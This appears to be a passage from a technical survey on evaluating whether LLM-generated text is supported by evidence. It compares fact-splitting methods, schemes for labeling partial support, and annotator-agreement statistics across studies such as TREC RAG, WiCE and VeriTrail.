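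Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test called MontageLie from such texts. They took 1,303 summaries of TV episodes and literary works and had GPT-4o-mini list the events in each. They then shuffled each list and had the model write a new summary one event at a time, as if the events had happened in the shuffled order. Annotators checked a sample of 200 new summaries and found that nearly all kept the story's events but changed its meaning.

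An evaluator had to score the accurate summaries higher than the shuffled ones. GPT-4o-mini performed every step in the three methods below, and the results are AUROC scores.

| Method | Average | Most shuffled | Least shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, Min and colleagues' procedure | 50.5 | 50.9 | 49.7 |
| Whole summary in one prompt | 64.2 | 68.8 | 58.6 |
| DoveScore | 65.3 | 69.1 | 57.9 |

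FActScore did no better than chance. A stronger model might improve the result in the second row, since GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024, but it wouldn't fix FActScore, because splitting removes the order of events before the verifier checks the subclaims. A splitter that keeps words like "after" would help only where the text states the order explicitly.

DoveScore is Zheng and colleagues' attempt to keep the subclaims and check their order too. It separates events from lasting descriptions, checks each one against the source, and compares the order of the supported events in the two texts. The score is

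a × (share of events supported) × (order score) + (1 − a) × (share of descriptions supported),

where a is the proportion of subclaims that are events. The order score is 1 minus the share of event pairs that are in the wrong order. Take a summary with six events and two descriptions, all supported, in which 3 of the 15 pairs of events are reversed. The order score is 0.8 and the DoveScore is 0.75 × 1 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.85, while ordinary factual precision would be 100%. In the tests, this brought splitting level with reading the whole summary, but barely past it.

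A biography made of true subclaims can also describe a person who never existed. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) asked five models for biographies of people who share a name with others, and supplied Wikipedia passages that could cover several people with that name. One Llama model merged two men named Dick Hanley, a swimmer and a footballer, into one man with the swimmer's birth year (1936) and the footballer's death year (1970). Every subclaim has support somewhere in Wikipedia, so the biography's FActScore is 100%.

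Their correction, D-FActScore, groups the subclaims that a reader would take to be about the same person, finds the Wikipedia page that best fits each group, and checks the whole group against that page alone. The score for a biography that blended three men named John Hemming fell from 100% to 71%. When people scored the biographies by hand, the corrected scores were 8% to 16% lower for the models that mixed people up. This failure is easier to fix than a misleading order of events, because the evaluator only has to restrict which evidence each subclaim may use.

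### What the answer leaves out

An answer can also mislead by omission, and a list of its subclaims doesn't include what the answer left out. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) measured this with ASQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions whose reference answers cover several interpretations. Half of the 400 test answers copied the reference, and the other half gave only some of its content. The correct label for the incomplete answers was "partially supported", even if they contained no errors.

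In a single prompt, each model either split the answer and checked each part, judged the answer as a whole, or split the reference and checked whether the answer covered it. The table shows the share of correct labels.

| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the answer | 77.8% | 56.5% | 55.0% |
| Judge it whole | 85.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% |
| Split the reference | 97.5% | 93.3% | 86.8% |

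When GPT-4.1 split the answer, it recognized only 16% of the incomplete answers. This may be because the instructions for splitting didn't mention completeness, while those for judging the whole answer did. But in a smaller test with Opus 4.6, a splitting prompt with a completeness instruction did no better. Splitting was more accurate than judging the whole answer on questions that invite common misconceptions, where the wrong answers contradict the reference. The gain was 0.5 to 3.3 points, and it was significant for only two of four models.

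Zhang also relabeled 60 of the answers by hand, and marked nine of the incomplete ones as fully supported. One of the nine gave the date the states ratified the 13th Amendment to the US Constitution but left out the date Congress passed it, which the reference included. Under the new labels, splitting the answer was more accurate than judging it whole for all three models, by one or two answers out of 60, and splitting the reference came last. The ranking of the methods therefore depends on whether "partially supported" includes answers that are correct but incomplete.

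## What does "partially supported" mean?

A statement is partially supported when the evidence backs some but not all of it. The Velo Bridge claim is partially supported because the two-sentence passage backs three of its five subclaims. Researchers can have a judge choose this label for a whole sentence, use a rule to derive it from the labels of subclaims, or derive it from the words that an annotator marks as unsupported. All three methods give the Velo Bridge claim the same label, but they can give different results for its parts.

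### Judging a whole sentence

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) is a series of evaluations for search systems. In 2024, one of its tasks was to answer questions with citations to web passages. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, describe how judges compared each sentence of an answer with the first passage it cited and chose one of three labels:

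- **Full support**: the passage supports all of the information in the sentence.
- **Partial support**: the passage supports some of the information but not other parts.
- **No support**: the passage is completely irrelevant and supports no part of the sentence.

A sentence without a citation automatically got "no support".

One answer stated that John Mayer was 11 years older than Taylor Swift, that the age gap and his reputation as a playboy reportedly strained their relationship, and that Swift felt taken advantage of. The cited passage gives the age gap and calls Mayer a "notorious playboy". A human judge and the language model GPT-4o both chose "partial support", presumably because the passage doesn't mention the strain or Swift's feelings. The label doesn't show which parts lack support, so a reader has to compare the texts again to find out.

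The wording also doesn't cover a passage that is about the right subject but supports nothing in the sentence, since such a passage isn't "completely irrelevant". GPT-4o's prompt avoids this by defining "no support" only as a passage that supports no part of the statement. But it describes partial support as other parts of the statement being "missing" from the passage, so a sentence that is half supported and half contradicted has no obvious label.

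### Combining the labels of subclaims

For WiCE, Kamoi and colleagues had annotators label only subclaims. A rule then gave each full claim its label:

- If every subclaim is supported, the claim is supported.
- If every subclaim is not supported, the claim is not supported.
- Any other combination makes the claim partially supported.

Under this rule, the Velo Bridge claim would be partially supported whether the evidence backed one, three or four of its five subclaims. The label is still more informative than the usual one in entailment datasets. Kamoi and colleagues point out that partly supported and wholly unsupported statements would both be "neutral" in those datasets.

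The rule ignores anything the splitter left out. It also misses relations between subclaims, such as the order of events in the Shine Limited sentence. A judge who reads the whole sentence might notice if the order is wrong.

### Marking the unsupported words

The subclaims in WiCE can be partially supported too. An annotator saw the cited article as a list of numbered sentences, next to the claim, its preceding context and its subclaims. For each subclaim, the annotator worked through these steps:

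1. Choose between "supported" and a single option for anything less, "partially supported / not supported".
2. Select the article's supporting sentences, if there are any.
3. If the subclaim is less than fully supported, highlight the words that lack support.

A subclaim counted as not supported if the annotator highlighted every word, and as partially supported if they highlighted only some of the words.

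Kamoi and colleagues give the example of the "Aerobus", a Montreal airport bus. One subclaim says it was privately operated by Groupe La Québécoise. The cited article mentions "La Québécoise's Aérobus shuttle service", which supports most of the subclaim. The words "privately" and "Groupe" are marked as unsupported, so the subclaim is partially supported. Another subclaim, that a new bus route replaced the Aerobus, is fully supported. The full claim is partially supported because of the two marked words in the first subclaim.

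Five workers labeled each subclaim in the development and test sets, and the majority decided the label. Five votes for three labels can fail to produce a majority only by splitting two, two and one. There are three ways for this to happen:

| Supported | Partially supported | Not supported | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | Partially supported |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | Removed |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Removed |

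The tie rule in the first row favors "partially supported" over "not supported". This is reasonable, since four of the five workers agree that the evidence falls short and differ only over whether it supports any part of the subclaim. In the other two cases, Kamoi and colleagues considered the subclaim too subjective and removed it along with the claim it came from. This removed 12.5% of the claims in the development set.

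They could have kept these cases by ordering the labels from "not supported" to "supported" and taking the middle vote, which is "partially supported" in all three rows. Dropping two of the three patterns removed subclaims on which workers disagreed about full support, so the published dataset probably has fewer borderline cases than ordinary text does.

Workers who agree on the label can still highlight different words. The final set of unsupported words contains every word highlighted by any worker who chose "partially supported". If one worker marked only "privately" and another only "Groupe", both words would be in the set. For this part of the dataset, Kamoi and colleagues left out subclaims where any worker's selection differed from the final set by more than three tokens, which removed about a quarter of the partially supported subclaims in the development set.

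### Where the methods disagree

The table applies each method to the full Velo Bridge claim and to the two subclaims that the passage doesn't fully support.

| Statement | Whole-statement judgment | Combined labels of smaller parts | Marked words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full claim | Partially supported | Partially supported | Partially supported |
| The Velo Bridge opened after two years of delay. | Partially supported, if the judge counts the opening as a part | Partially supported, if a splitter separates the opening from the delay | Partially supported, if the annotator marks only "after two years of delay" |
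| Ana Ruiz is Spanish. | Not supported | Nothing to combine | Partially supported, if the annotator marks only "Spanish" |

The subclaim about the delay includes a fact that the passage supports, that the bridge opened. This counts as partial support if the labeler sees the opening as part of what the subclaim asserts, but not if they see it as background. Under the earlier two-label scheme, the subclaim was "not supported".

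"Ana Ruiz is Spanish" contains one piece of information, and the passage doesn't support it. A judge who looks for supported information should therefore choose "not supported". But the passage mentions Ana Ruiz, so an annotator might leave her name unhighlighted. The label would then be "partially supported", even though the passage supports nothing that the subclaim asserts.

This difference can also affect the full claim's label. If the only evidence were "Ana Ruiz once painted a picture of the Velo Bridge," it would support none of the five subclaims, so a judge should choose "no support". But an annotator who never highlights names would mark all five as partially supported, and WiCE's rule would then give the full claim the same label. Highlighting instructions should therefore state whether to highlight the subject of a sentence when the evidence doesn't support what the sentence asserts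 about it.

### What partial support is not

Partial support is easy to confuse with several other situations. The examples below all use the statement "The Velo Bridge opened in 1932 after two years of delay."

| Situation | Example of evidence | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Partial support | "The Velo Bridge opened in May 1932." | Nothing about a delay |
| Contradiction | "The Velo Bridge opened in May 1932, exactly on schedule." | The delay is false, according to the evidence |
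| Conflicting sources | One history describes a two-year delay, and another has the bridge opening on schedule. | The sources disagree about the delay |
| Insufficient evidence | "Floods often held up building work near the Velo Bridge." | On topic, but settles neither the year nor the delay |
| Weak evidence for the whole claim | In late 1932, a newspaper complained that the Velo Bridge had cost the town two extra years of ferry fares. | Hints at both the year and the delay without establishing either |
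| A labeler's uncertainty | "The Velo Bridge opened in May 1932, two years later than the town had hoped." | The labeler can't decide whether a disappointed hope counts as a delay |

A statement can be partly supported and partly contradicted, as in the second row. WiCE has no label for contradiction, so an annotator would highlight "after two years of delay" in both of the first two rows, and the statement would count as partially supported in each. Walden and colleagues distinguish missing evidence from contradiction with a scale from −1 to 1. A score between 0 and 1 means the claim is partially supported, with some evidence missing but no part likely to be false. A score between −1 and 0 means it is partially refuted, so the claim as a whole must be false even though some parts are likely true. The first row would get a positive score and the second a negative one.

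However, the scale has no separate score for weak evidence. A score of 0 means that the claim is equally likely to be true or false, which suggests that the scores measure probability. But the definition of partial support is about whether parts of the claim lack support. An annotator could reasonably give 0.5 both to a claim with half its parts established and to one with weak evidence for every part.

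Conflicting sources and uncertain labelers each got their own place in the annotation that Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, used to test a system for detecting hallucinations. Their annotators checked claims against news articles. One of the practice examples was "As of 2021, India overtook China as the country with the largest population." The annotators were to choose a label by working down this list:

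1. If the articles back every part, the claim is supported.
2. If they date the change to 2022, one part is refuted, even if the rest has support.
3. If they disagree and nothing resolves the conflict, the evidence is conflicting. Annotators could use publication dates to resolve a conflict, but not their opinion of which article was more trustworthy.
4. If they confirm the change but give no date, the evidence is insufficient.

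A fifth option was for claims that the annotator didn't understand. Annotators recorded uncertainty in a separate column, whichever label they chose. If they weren't sure whether some evidence was strong enough, they were to choose the label they leaned toward and note their doubt, instead of calling the evidence conflicting. Agreement was higher for claims that nobody had marked as uncertain (a coefficient of 0.68) than for the others (0.38).

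An undated report that India had overtaken China would count as "insufficient evidence" under these instructions, but Kamoi and colleagues would call the claim partially supported. Both descriptions are accurate because partial evidence is one kind of insufficient evidence. In their prompt for checking claims directly, Wang and colleagues use "not enough evidence" more broadly, both when part of a claim can't be verified and when sources conflict about a part. They use "refute" when the evidence contradicts any part of the claim and nothing supports that part.

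The correct but incomplete answers that Zhang labels "partially supported" are a different case again.

### Absent and insufficient evidence

If labels such as "not enough information" cover both missing and incomplete evidence, a verifier may learn to recognize only the easier of the two. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, tested this with claims from scientific papers. They kept the supported and refuted claims comparable and changed only the evidence attached to the "not enough information" examples. Some versions used absent evidence, which was either a fixed placeholder or an unrelated passage. Others used insufficient evidence, which was a passage that didn't settle the claim but either shared many words with it or came from a paper cited for it.

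For the subclaim about the delay, "No evidence found" would be a placeholder, while the sentence about floods near the bridge would be related but insufficient.

A small language model trained on placeholders recognized other placeholders perfectly but never recognized insufficient evidence. The same happened with two other small models, in all five training runs of each. The next table shows the first model's results on 54 examples where people had confirmed that the evidence was related but insufficient, so the correct answer was always "not enough information".

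| Evidence in the "not enough information" training examples | Correct | Wrongly "supported" | Wrongly "refuted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | 0% | 87% | 13% |
| Unrelated passage | 22% | 57% | 21% |
| Passage sharing many words with the claim | 69% | 14% | 17% |
| Unhelpful passage from a cited paper | 68% | 7% | 25% |

Models trained on absent evidence mostly accepted claims they should have left undecided. They had apparently learned that any relevant text settles a claim. Training on a mixture of all the constructions worked best, with 92% correct.

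A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, got 96% of the 54 examples right before any extra training, partly because it predicted "not enough information" too often in general. After training on placeholders, it got 1% right, so poor training data can make a capable model lose this ability.

In a similar test with claims that need several facts, Qiu and colleagues removed one of the required facts from the evidence. One claim was that Brett Herron's team competes in two rugby competitions, the Pro14 and the European Rugby Champions Cup. A verifier trained on placeholders still classified the claim as supported, with a probability of 98%. This mistake is the biggest concern when evaluating partly supported text, because such text usually comes with relevant evidence.

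The study doesn't measure how well verifiers recognize partial support specifically. When annotators sorted 195 of the insufficient examples by type, they classed 102 as near misses, 62 as only broadly on topic and 31 as partial. The 54 test examples were too few to compare these types. The annotators also found the types hard to tell apart. Two of them agreed on the main label 94% of the time, but when both chose "not enough information", they agreed on the type only 55% of the time.

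Whether a claim counts as partly supported or undecided also depends on which evidence the labeler has. *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) labeled the same 800 claims from peer reviews twice, once against the discussion between the authors and the reviewers, and once against the paper itself. Two language models chose the labels, and a person settled their disagreements.

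| Label | Evidence from the discussion | Evidence from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 217 | 207 |
| Partially supported | 310 | 93 |
| Not supported | 189 | 141 |
| Not determined | 84 | 359 |

The number of supported claims barely changed, but the number of partially supported ones fell by more than two-thirds. Authors often respond to a criticism by accepting part of it or correcting it, but the paper may contain nothing that shows whether the criticism is right. A count of partially supported claims is therefore hard to interpret unless you know what the labelers read.

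### Failing anything short of full support

VeriTrail, the system that Metropolitansky and Larson tested, avoids the label altogether. It checks claims in texts that language models produce in several steps, such as a summary of a book built from summaries of its chapters, and traces where unsupported content entered. Each claim gets one of three verdicts:

- **Fully supported**: the source strongly implies the entire claim, so a careful reader would infer it without assumptions or outside knowledge.
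- **Not fully supported**: the source doesn't strongly imply at least one part. It may contradict that part, only weakly imply it or not address it.
- **Inconclusive**: the source is ambiguous or conflicting, and neither of the other verdicts is clearly better.

The Velo Bridge claim is "not fully supported", and so is a version in which every detail is invented. VeriTrail splits claims into subclaims only to help a language model look for evidence and consider every part, and its verdict applies to the whole claim. For example, if a source confirms that a company bought two startups but not that it did so to expand into healthcare, a claim that combines the purchases with that motive would be "not fully supported".

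This strictness removes the main disagreement between the earlier methods. It no longer matters whether an annotator highlights Ana Ruiz's name, because "Ana Ruiz is Spanish" fails either way. But labelers still have to decide whether evidence implies a claim strongly enough, as with the newspaper's complaint about ferry fares.

Some strict prompts also leave room for judgment about which parts of a claim matter. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) includes a two-label prompt for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in which the model must judge whether the evidence supports every "materially important" part of a claim. A missing fact, wrong number, wrong name or overly broad statement makes the claim "not supported" if it is important enough. A model that treated Ruiz's nationality as a minor detail could ignore it, which VeriTrail's rule would not allow.

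These schemes give a reader different information about the same text:

| Scheme | What a reader learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| TREC | Whether the cited passage backs all, some or none of a sentence | Which parts lack support, and whether the passage contradicts them |
| WiCE | Which subclaims and words lack support | Whether the evidence contradicts them |
| Walden and colleagues' scale | Whether evidence is missing or makes the claim false | Which part has the problem |
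| Wang and colleagues' prompt | Whether the evidence contradicts any part | Whether an undecided claim has partial support, no support or conflicting evidence |
| VeriTrail's verdicts | Whether the source backs the entire claim | How much of a failed claim has support, and whether any of it is false |

The strict verdict suits a reader who wants to know which claims to rely on without further checking. It is less useful to someone correcting the text, because it doesn't distinguish a claim that can be fixed by deleting two words from one that has to be removed.

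An evaluator can also collect detailed labels and simplify them later. Metropolitansky and Larson merged "at least one part is refuted" and "insufficient evidence" into "not fully supported" to match VeriTrail's verdicts. If they had started with the merged label, splitting it would have meant labeling the claims again. None of the schemes in the table shows both which words lack support and whether the evidence contradicts them, but WiCE's procedure could do so with one more question for each highlighted passage.

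## How well do annotators agree on partial support?

Two annotators can disagree about whether support is full or partial even when they read the same sentence and evidence and follow the same definitions. Studies differ widely on how often this happens. In one, two annotators of peer reviews agreed almost perfectly. In another, a human judge and a language model agreed on "partial support" only slightly more often than chance would predict.

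### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. It can be high just by chance when both annotators favor the same label. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) reports that two annotators agreed on 87.8% of 49 claims. They would match 50% of the time by chance if each called half of the claims supported, but 82% of the time if each called 90% of them supported, in which case 87.8% would be only a small improvement over chance.

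Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative for anything worse than chance. For the 49 claims, kappa would be 0.76 if each annotator called half of them supported, but 0.32 if each called 90% of them supported.

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 language models answer clinical questions and back up each claim with quotes from medical guidelines. Another model, the judge, decided how well the quotes supported each claim. One claim was that a patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from 12 weeks of pregnancy. The quote gave the dose but not the week, so the claim was partially supported. To test the judge, two of the researchers labeled 70 claims without seeing its labels. The table compares the first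 researcher's labels with the judge's. "Neither" means that the quotes contradict the claim or don't support any of it.

| | Judge: fully | Judge: partially | Judge: neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator: fully | 30 | 4 | 0 | 34 |
| Annotator: partially | 0 | 26 | 2 | 28 |
| Annotator: neither | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 30 | 30 | 10 | 70 |

The calculation takes three steps:

1. **Observed agreement.** The two labels match in 30 + 26 + 8 = 64 of 70 cases, or 0.914.
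2. **Chance agreement.** The annotator chose "fully" 34 times and the judge 30 times, so by chance both would choose it in (34/70) × (30/70) = 0.208 of cases. The same calculation gives 0.171 for "partially" and 0.016 for "neither". Before rounding, these add up to 0.396.
3. **Kappa.** (0.914 − 0.396) / (1 − 0.396) = 0.858.

Plain kappa treats every disagreement alike. But the three labels have an order, and confusing "fully" with "neither" is worse than confusing "fully" with "partially". Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a penalty that depends on the distance between the labels:

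weighted kappa = 1 − (average penalty observed) / (average penalty expected by chance)

With quadratic weights, the penalty is the square of the distance between two labels, which makes it 1 for neighboring labels and 4 for labels at opposite ends of the scale. All six disagreements in the table are between neighboring labels, and the average penalty is 6/70, or 0.086. The average penalty expected by chance is 0.959, so weighted kappa is 0.911.

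| Pair | Matches out of 70 | Kappa | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 and the judge | 64 | 0.858 | 0.911 |
| Annotator 2 and the judge | 62 | 0.810 | 0.834 |
| The two annotators | 64 | 0.853 | 0.858 |

The first and last pairs have the same number of matches and almost the same kappa. The two annotators have a lower weighted kappa because, for one claim, one of them chose "fully" and the other chose "neither".

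These coefficients are high, but they don't show that the judge was stricter in every disagreement with either annotator. The judge labeled 55% of the 7,049 claims with usable quotes as fully supported. If it was equally strict throughout, the annotators would have labeled 61% to 63% as fully supported.

Replacing the judge has a larger effect. Zhang and colleagues had two other models label the same 7,049 claims:

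| Judge | Fully | Partially | Neither | Kappa with DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (main judge) | 55% | 43% | 2% | – |
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 46% | 1% | 0.788 |
| Grok 4.3 | 43% | 48% | 9% | 0.647 |

The share of claims that Grok 4.3 labeled as fully supported was 12 percentage points lower than the main judge's, although a kappa of 0.647 would usually count as substantial agreement.

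### Crowd workers on Wikipedia claims

For WiCE, Kamoi and colleagues hired 23 online workers who had passed a test with three examples, some of them deliberately difficult. Cohen's kappa compares only two labelers, and each development subclaim had five, so the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

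Alpha for agreement on the three labels was 0.62, which the paper describes as reasonable. The final labels in the development set were 55.8% supported, 18.2% partially supported and 25.9% not supported. Two people choosing labels at random in those proportions would disagree 59% of the time. If alpha counts all disagreements equally, pairs of workers disagreed 38% as often as that, or on roughly 22% of subclaims.

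The published dataset contains less disagreement than this because it leaves out the 12.5% of development claims whose votes gave no usable majority.

Workers also agreed less often on the evidence for partial support, choosing identical evidence sentences in 34.4% of partially supported cases, compared with 56.1% of supported ones. So even when workers agree that a subclaim is partially supported, they may base that label on different sentences.

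Agreement looks higher when the only question is whether a subclaim is fully supported. The researchers labeled 50 test claims themselves, and their answers to this two-way question matched the dataset's for 94.4% of the subclaims.

### Human judges and GPT-4o at TREC

The largest comparison comes from TREC 2024, where NIST's judges and GPT-4o used the three support labels described in the previous section. Thakur and colleagues report 6,742 judgments that people made from scratch, covering answers from 45 submissions on 22 topics. GPT-4o gave the same label 56% of the time, and the kappa calculated from the published counts is about 0.33.

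The counts also show how much each label contributed to the agreement:

| Label | Human judge chose it | GPT-4o chose it | Both chose it | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full support | 40.8% | 46.1% | 30.4% | 18.8% |
| Partial support | 24.5% | 35.9% | 11.9% | 8.8% |
| No support | 34.7% | 18.0% | 13.7% | 6.2% |

GPT-4o and the human judge both chose "partial support" in 11.9% of cases, only about three percentage points more than expected by chance. When GPT-4o chose this label, the human judge agreed a third of the time. In about five-sixths of all disagreements, one of the two had chosen "partial support". In the most common disagreement, which made up 15.1% of all judgments, GPT-4o labeled a sentence partially supported and the human judge labeled it unsupported.

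In a second condition, human judges saw GPT-4o's label and could change it. Across 4,165 judgments, the final labels matched GPT-4o's in 72% of cases, with a kappa of about 0.57. The judges kept 59% of its "partial support" labels.

The second figure probably overstates how well people and GPT-4o agree. A judge who is torn between "full" and "partial" has a reason to keep whichever label is already there. Thakur and colleagues observe that the judges tended to agree with GPT-4o unless it had made an obvious mistake. So the 72% partly reflects judges accepting labels they might not have chosen on their own.

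Some of the increase may have come from judges correcting their own mistakes, though. They sometimes missed a supporting statement in the middle of a passage, and a "full support" label from GPT-4o could have prompted them to look again. The two conditions also covered different topics, so the 14 topics with visible labels may have been easier. To separate these effects, judges would have to label the same sentences with and without GPT-4o's labels. Until someone does that, 56% is the better estimate of independent agreement.

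#### The disputed cases

To find out who was right when they disagreed, Thakur and colleagues had another person label 537 of the disputed cases from scratch.

| Condition of the original judgment | Matched the first human judge | Matched GPT-4o | Kappa with the first human judge | Kappa with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 31% | 51% | −0.03 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o's label visible | 37% | 52% | 0.07 | 0.27 |

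The new judge agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the first judge, which suggests that many of the disagreements were not GPT-4o's mistakes. But these kappas don't measure overall agreement, because the sample contains only cases where the first judge and GPT-4o chose different labels. The new judge could match at most one of them in each case, and the sample excluded the easy cases on which all three would agree.

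A rough upper limit on overall agreement is more informative. If the new judge had accepted every from-scratch label on which the first judge and GPT-4o agreed, it would have matched the first judge in about 70% of all cases and GPT-4o in about 78%. Both figures are far higher than one might expect from the kappas of −0.03 and 0.29.

The judges also favored different labels in the disputed cases. The original human judges chose "no support" for 47% of them, the new human judge chose "full support" for 50%, and GPT-4o chose "partial support" for about half. A second model, Llama 3.1 405B, also chose "partial support" for about half and agreed with GPT-4o more than with the original human judges. The two models may share a bias, so their agreement is weaker evidence for GPT-4o than the new human judge's labels are.

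#### TREC 2025

TREC repeated the exercise the next year with longer questions. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) compare NIST's judges with GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, using the same three labels. The model ranked the competing systems in much the same order as the human judges, although scores for individual questions varied more. The researchers conclude that the model is a reliable substitute for human judges for comparing whole systems. In 2024, GPT-4o's rankings were also close to the human ones, despite the 56% match on individual labels.

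A consistent bias does little to change a ranking, because it affects every system similarly. Individual errors can also cancel out in an average, as they did for one of Min and colleagues' automatic verifiers. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) gives a small example. People and GPT-5.4 scored, from 0 to 2, how well the retrieved text supported a chatbot's answers to students' questions about policies. Their averages were almost identical, at 1.63 and 1.67, but their weighted kappa was only 0.40.

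### Easier distinctions than "partial"

In two studies from 2026, labelers had trouble with "partially supported" but seemed to do better on a simpler question.

*SimInter* (Shahabi, Roshandel and colleagues, 2026) creates simulated moviegoers for testing recommendation chatbots. A language model interviews each simulated person and adds traits to that person's profile, such as how they make decisions or how picky they are. Three annotators checked 105 of these traits, judging whether the interview and the original profile supported each one.

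One annotator labeled 24.8% of the 105 traits supported, another 41.9% and the third 68.6%. The first and third therefore disagreed about full support for at least 46 traits. By majority vote, 41.0% were supported, but a panel with two annotators as lenient as the third could have reported a much higher figure.

Counting partial support makes the result look much more stable. By majority vote, 94.3% of the traits were at least partially supported, and the annotators disagreed mainly about whether support was full or partial. Each pair of annotators chose labels within one step of each other for 97% to 98% of the traits, which is easy when nearly every label is either "supported" or "partially supported", but their weighted kappas were between 0.40 and 0.52.

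The other study, *GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), describes a system that drafts answers to legal questions and checks each claim against the source it cites. The checker labels each claim as supported, partial, unsupported or miscited (the answer cites the wrong rule). Two annotators with legal training labeled 148 claims without seeing the checker's labels. They agreed with each other on 88.5% of the claims (kappa = 0.846).

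The researchers compared the checker's labels with the annotators' on the 131 claims where the annotators agreed. The checker chose the same label for only 45.8% of them (kappa 0.275). Its least reliable label was "miscited", which it gave to 35 claims and got right for only 15.

However, the checker's F1 was 0.837 when it only had to detect whether a claim had a problem. Qian and colleagues therefore recommend that readers trust its warnings but treat the specific label as advisory.

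That F1 is less impressive than it looks. The published rates imply these counts:

| | Annotators found a problem | Annotators found none |
|---|---|---|
| Checker raised a warning | 77 | 19 |
| Checker accepted the claim | 11 | 24 |

A checker that raised a warning for all 131 claims would catch all 88 problems and have an F1 of 0.80. The real checker's F1 is only slightly higher, although it has the advantage of accepting some claims. The annotators found problems in 11 of the 35 claims it accepted. The sample was designed to contain equal numbers of claims with each of the checker's four labels, so the checker had raised a warning for three-quarters of them. Its F1 could be quite different on ordinary legal answers.

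The annotators' agreement shows that people with legal training can apply the four labels consistently to these claims. But both annotators were collaborators on the project, and outside lawyers might agree with each other less.

### High agreement, but only for the same evidence

Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues report the highest agreement of these studies. For *Peerify*, two annotators trained in computer science labeled 300 claims from peer reviews as supported, partially supported, not supported or not determined. Their kappa was about 0.96, even though 107 of the claims ended up as partially supported, the difficult label.

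The annotators had detailed guidelines with examples and used the discussion between reviewers and authors as evidence. This discussion probably made the task easier, because authors often say outright how much of a criticism they accept. The dataset's original labels, which language models helped produce from the same discussions, matched the annotators' labels for 90.3% of the claims.

Such high agreement might suggest that partial support is a stable property of a claim. The full set of 800 claims shows that it isn't. When the evidence changed from the discussions to the papers, the number of partially supported claims fell from 310 to 93, and the individual labels changed even more than those totals suggest:

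| | Result |
|---|---|
| Claims with the same label from both kinds of evidence | 175 of 800 |
| Kappa between the two sets of labels | 0.02 |
| Claims labeled partially supported both times | 39 |
| Number expected by chance | 36 |

Partial support from the discussion is therefore almost no help in predicting whether the paper partially supports a claim. The same procedure produced both sets of labels, so they most likely differ because the evidence changed.

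Five models tested as automatic verifiers read passages from the papers and matched the annotators' labels for only 23% to 34% of the 300 claims. Those labels came from the discussions, which the models hadn't seen, so much of the mismatch may be unrelated to how well the models judge support.

### Comparing coefficients

It would be tempting to rank these studies by their coefficients and conclude that partial support is clearest in peer reviews and least clear in web answers. But the numbers measure different things:

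| Study | Labelers compared | Sample | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues | Two annotators | 300 claims from peer reviews | Kappa 0.96 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Annotator 1 and a model | 70 claims, chosen by the model's labels | Kappa 0.86 |
| Qian and colleagues | Two annotators | 148 claims, chosen by the checker's labels | Kappa 0.85 |
| Kamoi and colleagues | Five workers per subclaim | Wikipedia subclaims, many easy ones removed | Alpha 0.62 |
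| Shahabi and colleagues | Pairs of three annotators | 105 traits of simulated people | Weighted kappa 0.40–0.52 |
| Thakur and colleagues | A human judge and GPT-4o | 6,742 sentences with cited passages | Kappa 0.33 |

The choice of coefficient alone can change how studies rank on agreement. The from-scratch judgments at TREC give an unweighted kappa of 0.33, but 0.51 with quadratic weights. Merging "partial support" with "no support" gives 0.47. Because *SimInter* reports weighted kappas, the fair comparison is with 0.51, which puts TREC at the top of *SimInter*'s range instead of below it.

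Kappa also depends on how often each label occurs. Suppose two labelers each call 95 of 100 claims supported and agree on 94 of the 100. They would agree on 90.5% by chance, so their kappa is only 0.37. The annotator and the judge in the worked example agreed slightly less often, on 91.4% of claims, but had a kappa of 0.86 because their labels were more evenly spread. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), in which experts rate a model's summaries of legal reasoning, warns that kappa is unstable when most items get the same rating.

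Some researchers use a different coefficient in these cases, such as Gwet's AC1, whose estimate of chance agreement is less sensitive to a dominant label. Shahabi and colleagues report an AC1 of 0.89 for whether a trait had any support. A kappa-style coefficient for the same judgments was lower. Neither coefficient is wrong, but readers could judge the agreement very differently depending on which one they saw.

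Agreement also depends on how researchers choose their examples. Kamoi and colleagues used an entailment model to remove claims that were easy to support, and kept only 16.3% of the original claims after all their filters. Workers would probably have agreed more often on the full set. In *Verifiable by Construction*, "neither" made up 14% of the sample but only 2% of the judge's labels overall. Adjusting for this raises the first annotator's kappa with the judge only from 0.86 to about 0.88, but the effect could be larger in other studies.

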